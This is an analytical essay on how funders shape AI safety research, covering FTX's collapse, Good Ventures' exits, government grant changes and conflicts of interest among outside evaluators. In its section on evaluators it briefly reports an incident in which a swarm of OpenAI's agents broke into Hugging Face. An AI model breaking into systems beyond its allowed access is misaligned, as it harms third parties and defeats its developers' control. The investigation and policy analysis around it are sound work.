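Some research is neglected more for its method than its topic. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) investigated why researchers in AI safety and ethics seldom collect data from people through interviews, experiments, surveys or fieldwork, even though the field exists to prevent harm to people. These researchers more often use standard tests of models or ask a language model to simulate how a person would react.

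Bo and her co-authors surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17. They recruited mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The survey sample consisted of 32 technical researchers, 26 who study AI in its social setting, 25 in governance and 10 who work on ethical principles. About 71% worked in academia and more than 90% were in North America or Europe.

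Respondents broadly agreed that human research produces valuable evidence. The barriers that affected them most were a lack of time, funding and access to participants. Many also described tensions with their mentors or institutions. If participants are paid $15 an hour, a one-hour experiment with 1,000 people costs $15,000 before staff time, which is more than a Buterin fellow's research allowance for a year. A simulation with a language model doesn't require recruiting participants.

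Money can't be the whole explanation, because technical researchers also valued human methods less than their colleagues did and collaborated less across disciplines. A new grant for human studies might therefore attract mostly people who already do them. Some technical researchers criticized their field's habits, including reducing complicated harms to a single number.

The sample probably overstates the field's sympathy for human research. The conference brings several disciplines together, participants were unpaid, and people who volunteered for interviews were more likely to be interested in the subject. This bias is less likely to explain the gap between disciplines, since technical researchers who dislike human methods had less reason to respond.

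### The criticism that the field thinks alike

Some scholars think shared beliefs narrow AI safety research more than shortages of money do. According to a summary by Bo and colleagues, Ahmed and co-authors, like Gebru and Torres, argue that the field's ties to effective altruism, longtermism and rationalism have made its ideas too uniform and excluded outsiders. Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is a major moral priority, and rationalism is an online community devoted to better reasoning. Other critics say that a focus on technology has left little attention for AI's effects on society.

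The studies in this section give the criticism some support, because insiders defined the topics. Delaney and colleagues drew their categories mainly from seven research agendas and overviews, including one by Open Philanthropy. O'Brien and colleagues took many of theirs from an overview of problems with language models, then invited researchers who had written the best-known papers. A funder who helps write the list of recognised topics can influence research without rejecting any applications. The data also leave out people whose work fits none of the categories.

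There are reasonable replies to the charge of uniformity. Bo and her co-authors say the field has broadened in response to its critics and now includes technical work on governance and on the safety of whole systems. The Alignment Project's questions for economists and physicists are another sign of broadening. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review of 383 papers found much safety research with no focus on catastrophic risk, so the charge applies better to work on catastrophic risk than to the field as a whole. We would also expect some agreement if researchers were learning which problems matter.

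According to Bo and her co-authors, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four patterns in relations between the safety and ethics communities: open confrontation, ignoring each other, coexisting but working separately, and critical attempts to connect the two fields. Only the last is likely to change which questions either group asks. A funder could encourage it by requiring joint projects, but researchers might then add a partner from the other field just to qualify for the money.

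### Why influence and preference look the same

Suppose that 80 of a field's 100 researchers study evaluations and that its largest funder prefers evaluations. At least three histories could have led to this:

- Forty of the researchers wanted to do theory but switched to evaluations for the money.
- Forty theorists failed to get grants and left, and people who already liked evaluations replaced them.
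- The 80 researchers chose evaluations on their own, and the funder took their advice.

The publication record would be the same whether the funder changed people's topics, changed who was in the field, or had no effect on the topics.

A survey wouldn't settle the matter either, because respondents could sincerely give similar answers about which topics matter most in all three cases. Researchers who switched for money may have come to believe in their new subject, and the theorists who left would not be on the survey's mailing list. Respondents also may not know how much an early grant or a supervisor's project shaped their interests.

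A change in technology can also draw funders and researchers to the same topic at the same time. Monitoring a model's written reasoning became much more useful once companies released models that reason at length in words. Researchers took it up and companies paid for it, but neither group necessarily persuaded the other.

Even inside a company, where one organisation is both funder and employer, it is hard to tell who chooses the research topics. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman saying of OpenAI's researchers that "they’re going to work on what they’re going to work on". Researchers may choose their individual projects, but OpenAI decides whom to hire and which teams to keep, and it dissolved two teams devoted to long-term safety.

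Better evidence would come from comparing researchers who won a grant with similar researchers who narrowly missed one. The Alignment Project could make this comparison because it did not fund 41 of the 101 applicants it invited to submit full proposals. If most of those 41 pursued the topics they had proposed with other money, the fund had little effect on what they studied, but if they returned to their old subjects, it probably had a large one. The sample is small and the unsuccessful proposals may have been weaker, but the institute already has the names, topics and assessments it would need for the comparison.

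## What happened when funders left, arrived or changed their terms

When a funder and the researchers it pays want the same thing, a sudden change in funding is one of the few chances to separate the funder's influence from the researchers' own preferences. If the work continues unchanged after a donor leaves, the donor probably wasn't the reason people chose it, but if the work stops, the money was at least necessary. AI safety has gone through several such changes since 2022, but hardly anyone has measured how they affected the research.

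### Why a comparison group matters

Suppose a safety nonprofit published 20 papers in the two years before it lost its main funder and 12 in the two years after. If similar nonprofits that kept their funders also fell from 20 papers to 15, then this one would probably have published five fewer papers anyway, and losing the funder explains only the other three.

Babina and her colleagues used this kind of comparison to study federal funding cuts. It works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends, which is hard to check in a field as small and fast-moving as AI safety. Without a comparison group, a case can still show when the money went, who lost it and whether anyone replaced it. Even that evidence over-represents organisations that survived, because those that closed have no staff left to answer questions about their funding.

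The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days later. Safety research changed a great deal over the following year, but a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of losing a large donor from the effect of ChatGPT's release.

### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Foundation opened the Future Fund in February 2022. By one estimate, it had given about $32 million to AI safety projects by the beginning of August. That is an annual rate of about $64 million, more than the $46 million Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in all of 2023. New funds often make many grants at first, so the Future Fund might not have kept up this pace.

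The FTX Future Fund closed within days of FTX's bankruptcy. Some grantees never received the money they had been promised, and Transformer describes nonprofits that had counted on such grants. Many recipients of grants made after 11 August 2022, three months before the filing, had to return them as part of the bankruptcy process. American bankruptcy law sometimes allows the recovery of payments made up to two years before a filing, so groups paid earlier couldn't be sure of keeping their grants either.

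Having to repay a grant can harm a research group more than never receiving it. Suppose a small group received $600,000 in September 2022, then hired three people and spent $100,000 by mid-November. If it has to repay the full amount, it must return the remaining $500,000 and find another $100,000 to replace what it has spent. If its application had been rejected in September, it would not have hired anyone.

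Jaan Tallinn's money covered some of the gap. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2023, close to what the Future Fund had given during its short existence. That total includes Lightspeed Grants, a new programme that planned to distribute $5 million in its first round. The Long-Term Future Fund gave about $4.3 million. Totals by funder don't show whether the money went to people who had lost FTX funding, and some of it would surely have gone to AI safety anyway.

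The collapse also left researchers with fewer places to apply. Counting only Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, the effective number of funders in 2023 was about 2.1. If the Future Fund had continued at $64 million a year and the others had given the same amounts, it would have been about 2.9. At half that rate it would have been 3.1, because the money would have been spread more evenly. These figures leave out governments, companies and smaller donors. The Future Fund's money and grant choices were both EA-aligned, so its loss slightly raised the share of funding from outside the movement.

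Nobody seems to have studied which projects ended. The August cutoff would make such a study possible, because groups that received grants in July 2022 were more likely to keep them than groups that received grants in September, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research. A researcher could use an archived copy of the fund's grant list to follow both groups and see how many were still working on the same topics two years later.

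Donors and charities now think of FTX when they consider the coming wealth from Anthropic. Jeff Kaufman of SecureBio told Transformer that donations from Anthropic's staff would be safer, because the shares came from lawful work and nobody could reclaim the gifts if the AI industry collapsed. That seems right, but it applies only to donations already received. A charity that hires people relying on a pledge would be as exposed to a fall in Anthropic's share price as the Future Fund's grantees were to FTX's failure.

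### Good Ventures narrows its giving

Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024 was much more orderly. On 14 June, Berger (2024) told the effective altruism community in *An update from Good Ventures* that the foundation would stop funding several kinds of work and would no longer enter new causes by default. According to Good Ventures, the exits amounted to less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. Ten percent of Coefficient Giving's own 2024 figure for AI safety is about $17 million, so the cuts to that field were smaller than that.

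The foundation told the affected grantees but didn't publish a list of them. Most of what is known comes from the organisations themselves. Later that year, several described their situations in a public forum thread, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*

| Work that lost support | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Welfare of wild animals | The Navigation Fund filled Wild Animal Initiative's gap through 2026; other projects lacked secure money |
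| Welfare of farmed shrimp and insects | The Navigation Fund covered the Shrimp Welfare Project and Rethink Priorities' insect work through 2026; scientists studying insect sentience replaced only part of their money |
| Digital minds (whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration) | Rethink Priorities raised some money but no long-term commitments; Good Ventures reopened the area in October 2025 |
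| Community building among school students | Leaf, one of the affected organisations, had found no replacement |
| Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong | Its head said Good Ventures had cut it off; it faced a large shortfall in late 2024 |

Very little of this work is AI safety research, so the funders' exits show more about how dependence on one donor works than about what happened to any safety topic.

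Good Ventures said it made the decision because it had added causes quickly and each new one took up its leaders' time and energy. It wanted to concentrate on strategies "on which our leaders feel more bought in". It apologised to grantees and said the decision didn't reflect the value of their work.

Some grantees suspected that the foundation was also worried about its reputation, especially among political liberals. In the forum thread, one participant flatly denied that Open Philanthropy avoided right-of-centre work, and another pointed to its grants to the Niskanen Center and the American Conservative Union. The American Conservative Union grant dates from 2021, so it is poor evidence of what the funder would support after 2024. When Good Ventures reopened digital minds as a funding area in October 2025, it also became willing to consider a wider range of right-of-centre work on AI policy.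 It must therefore have had some limit on such work before, though not necessarily for the reason its critics gave.

The statement also made clear that Good Ventures made the decision without Open Philanthropy's staff. Those staff could disagree about individual grants, but they could not keep a subject eligible for funding once the donors had ruled it out. Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy would also set a higher bar for recommending grants that needed much of Good Ventures' attention, so a topic could become harder to fund even if it was not listed among the areas Good Ventures was leaving.

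Those small percentages included most of the Shrimp Welfare Project's funding, 80–90% of which had come from Open Philanthropy. The project had time to react because its grant ran until the end of 2025, about 18 months after the announcement. The Navigation Fund agreed to cover the following year. That fund is financed by one rich donor, Jed McCaleb, so the project replaced one dominant funder with another.

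In AI safety, besides the areas it left in June, Good Ventures wasn't supporting most research on agent foundations (the mathematical theory of how rational agents behave), many think tanks outside the United States, or political campaigns, which foundations can't legally fund. One adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round guessed that groups in these categories could reach only about a quarter of philanthropic money for AI safety. He estimated that they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as other groups did. The fund had planned to give $5–15 million in that round and gave more than $19 million, but gaps remained.

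By one count, Open Philanthropy's total giving to AI safety still rose by more than a third between 2023 and 2024, though 2024 was not a good year for every part of the field.

Berger called such heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk", and Open Philanthropy began looking for other donors sooner than it had planned. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* he describes this as a major change in direction, made as Good Ventures approached the level of spending its founders wanted. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that the organisation directed more than $200 million from other donors in 2025. Outside donations did little for AI safety at first. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million over two years on Open Philanthropy's advice, mostly to global health.

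### American and British priorities in 2025

The NSF terminated somewhat more than 800 research grants in 2025, not counting those for science education. No one has published a count of how many concerned AI safety. If 1% did, about eight safety projects would have ended early, compared with 11 awards in the first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Anyone counting could easily miss robustness research classified as computer security.

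The fall in new awards, including graduate fellowships in some years, has probably harmed safety research more than the terminations have, and the harm is even harder to trace. A terminated grant has a named project and professor, and perhaps a student who now needs another source of income. When the agency makes fewer awards, the projects it would otherwise have funded are described only in rejected proposals, which it doesn't publish. Some professors will have decided not to apply.

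The last deadline for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems was in January 2024, a year before Donald Trump returned to office, so the same change of government probably doesn't explain why the programme ended. The Biden administration didn't announce a third round in its last year, and the Trump administration didn't revive the programme.

The administration did change the kind of safety research the government funds. AI Forge accepts work on attacks on models, which the old programme excluded, but its projects are much shorter. A professor who studies such attacks may therefore be better off, while one who wants four years to work out a theory is worse off, even if the government ends up spending more on safety in total.

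Britain also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and in June the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Many people read the removal of "safety" from both names as a retreat from the concerns that had led governments to set up the institutes.

By contrast, the British institute expanded its grants after changing its name. Under its old name, it had announced one scheme for outside researchers, the small Systemic AI Safety Grants. As the AI Security Institute, it opened the Challenge Fund and then the much larger Alignment Project, which is closer to the narrow definition of AI safety. The institute justifies the Alignment Project by saying that methods that work for current models may fail for more capable and autonomous ones, a central worry of people who study catastrophic risk. It may have planned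 the project before the name change, so the project can't be attributed to the change, but the change evidently didn't stop the work.

The American centre's new name could affect outside researchers mainly through the centre's advice to other agencies. Its part in AI Forge suggests it still considers interpretability, control and robustness worth studying.

Losing staff may matter more than losing a name. Berger told Smith that government institutes have "had a hard time keeping and retaining staff", which he sees as a reason for philanthropists to build expertise that regulators can hire later. But his own organisation also funds Resolution, where two of the people who ran the Alignment Project now work. Economists usually study crowding out in terms of money, but a philanthropist who funds an attractive new laboratory can also draw away the few officials who know how to run a public grant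 fund.

### Who pays the people who investigate AI companies

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in two nonprofits, Redwood Research and METR, to analyse the break-in. According to Smith, Redwood had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

Coefficient Giving's main donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, have a financial connection to Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Forbes India reports that the couple moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, and that it was worth an estimated $500 million in mid-November. Tuna said they wanted any large return to go to philanthropy and hoped to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Neither the couple nor their foundation owns a stake in OpenAI.

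The Next Web objects that the budget for scrutinising AI companies depends on those companies' share prices, and this objection applies to evaluators like Redwood. If a damaging report pushes the shares down, the evaluators' future budget shrinks too, which an evaluator could notice without instructions from anyone.

The size of the Anthropic stake is uncertain, so it is unclear how much the budget depends on the company. If the stake was still worth $500 million in February 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, it would be worth about $2 billion at the price of Anthropic's stock market listing. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* says Forbes later put the stake at up to 0.8% of the company, which would be worth as much as $12 billion at that price.

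Apart from the Anthropic stake, Moskovitz had about $11 billion in personal wealth and Good Ventures about $10 billion in late 2025. If Anthropic's shares lost half their value, the couple's philanthropic resources would fall by about 4% with the smaller stake and 18% with the largest possible one. Neither loss would force Coefficient Giving to abandon Redwood. The risk is greater than this calculation shows, because Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, whose owner, Meta, is also a large AI company, and a general collapse in AI shares would reduce both the Anthropic stake and his other wealth.

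Moving the shares to a nonprofit removes any personal profit, but the foundation still benefits from a high share price because it can then give away more. In the Hugging Face case, however, the stake gave the donors no reason to protect OpenAI, and any bias would have favored a harsh report on a competitor. The objection is stronger when an evaluator funded this way reviews Anthropic.

Berger's main reply is that nobody else would have paid. He told Smith that infrastructure like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support", that governments move slowly, and that companies shouldn't regulate themselves. He is defending his own organisation's record, but the history supports him, since Coefficient Giving was funding Redwood years before a company needed it to investigate an incident.

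#### Access as another form of dependence

The investigators' own account suggests that limited access to data put more direct pressure on their work than money did. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

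OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report. After the company commented on it, the two groups also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They stood by their findings and said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that they made some judgement calls because they worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident.

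This is unusually good evidence of influence because the people under pressure disclosed it. The two organisations were worried about access, which OpenAI controlled and no donor could have supplied, so a government grant of $36 million would not have removed the worry. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, similarly told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

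The companies have since argued with evaluators about who controls what gets published. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October 2026. OpenAI said it didn't want the right to approve whole reports. Anthropic said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators.

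Ten days later, Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access to its systems as its own risk assessment teams have. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. SecureBio, which reviews Anthropic's assessments of biological and chemical risks, is on the lowest of the company's three access tiers, where evaluators still need approval to publish. An organisation could therefore meet every test of financial independence and still need approval to publish its findings.

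#### Rules about donors

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. This excludes the most obvious conflicts, but it is less clear how the rule applies to an evaluator whose donors hold equity in that company.

Donations from Anthropic's staff may soon make that question harder to avoid. Transformer reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the company's new safety policy, said its employees know many people in the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" to potential reviewers.

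METR now states a stricter rule on donations from employees of AI companies than it once did, perhaps in response to this kind of problem. In an undated post, its founder Elizabeth Barnes wrote that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". At the time, METR would take donations from these employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. According to its donation page, *Why donate?*, METR now refuses gifts made by AI company employees or at their direction. This rule might still allow an employee to give to a pooled fund whose staff then choose to support METR.

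The stricter rule doesn't seem to have left METR short of money. In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. Companies still give it model access and free tokens, the units of text they normally charge for. METR discloses this on its website and says it will report any conflicts it can't remove.

Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the evaluators, thinks the problem lies more in a shared background than in any particular payment. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he looks at the 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which campaigns for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent", and finds the same people moving between organisations. One METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce, another Forum member. The chief executive of a third organisation, Guidelight, had worked for both OpenAI and Longview Philanthropy.

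Overlapping careers are common in small specialist fields and don't prove that anyone softened a finding, but they make it harder for an outsider to treat the 12 members' opinions as independent. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* accepts part of this criticism, saying that many of the funder's staff have close personal ties to organisations that benefit from its grants, and that such ties can both provide useful knowledge and create conflicts.

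### How quickly each kind of money can disappear

Philanthropic money has disappeared both faster and more slowly than government money. Much depends on how the funder pays.

| Source of money | How the change happened | Time to adjust |
|---|---|---|
| FTX Future Fund | Bankruptcy, with many recent grants returned | Days |
| Good Ventures' exits | Advance notice, with at least one existing grant running to its end | About 18 months for the Shrimp Welfare Project |
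| Terminated NSF grants | The government ended awards before their planned end dates | Little or none |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | No further calls after January 2024 | Up to four years for holders of the last awards |
| OpenAI's Superalignment programme | The company dissolved the team five months after announcing grants for outsiders | The grant to Oxford still went ahead |
| Thinking Machines credits | Unused credits expire | 12 months |

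Most company programmes for outside safety research give grants of a year or less, so a company that loses interest, as OpenAI did within months, can let its grants run out without breaking a promise to any outside researcher. No sudden cancellation of such grants is on record, but the programmes may be too new and too small to have had one.

Government grants looked safer than philanthropic ones until 2025, because an agency usually honours an award even after its priorities change. The terminations weakened that assumption. Public programmes can also change direction while still funded, as ARIA's Safeguarded AI did, and governments can be slow to set up new ones, as with AI Forge. The Navigation Fund, by contrast, agreed within about five months of the announcement to replace some of Good Ventures' grants.

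A laboratory is safest against a funder's change of mind when it has several years' money in the bank, because it then has time to look for another funder. A group that the Alignment Project pays each month, after the work is done, would feel a stoppage almost at once. Money in the bank protects less well against a donor's fraud, since a court can reclaim what the charity hasn't spent and some of what it has spent. A nonprofit that accepts a large gift from a new fortune therefore has a reason to ask how the donor made the fortune, as well as how long it will last.

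Replacement money can run out too. The Navigation Fund's published commitments to Good Ventures' former grantees end in December 2026.
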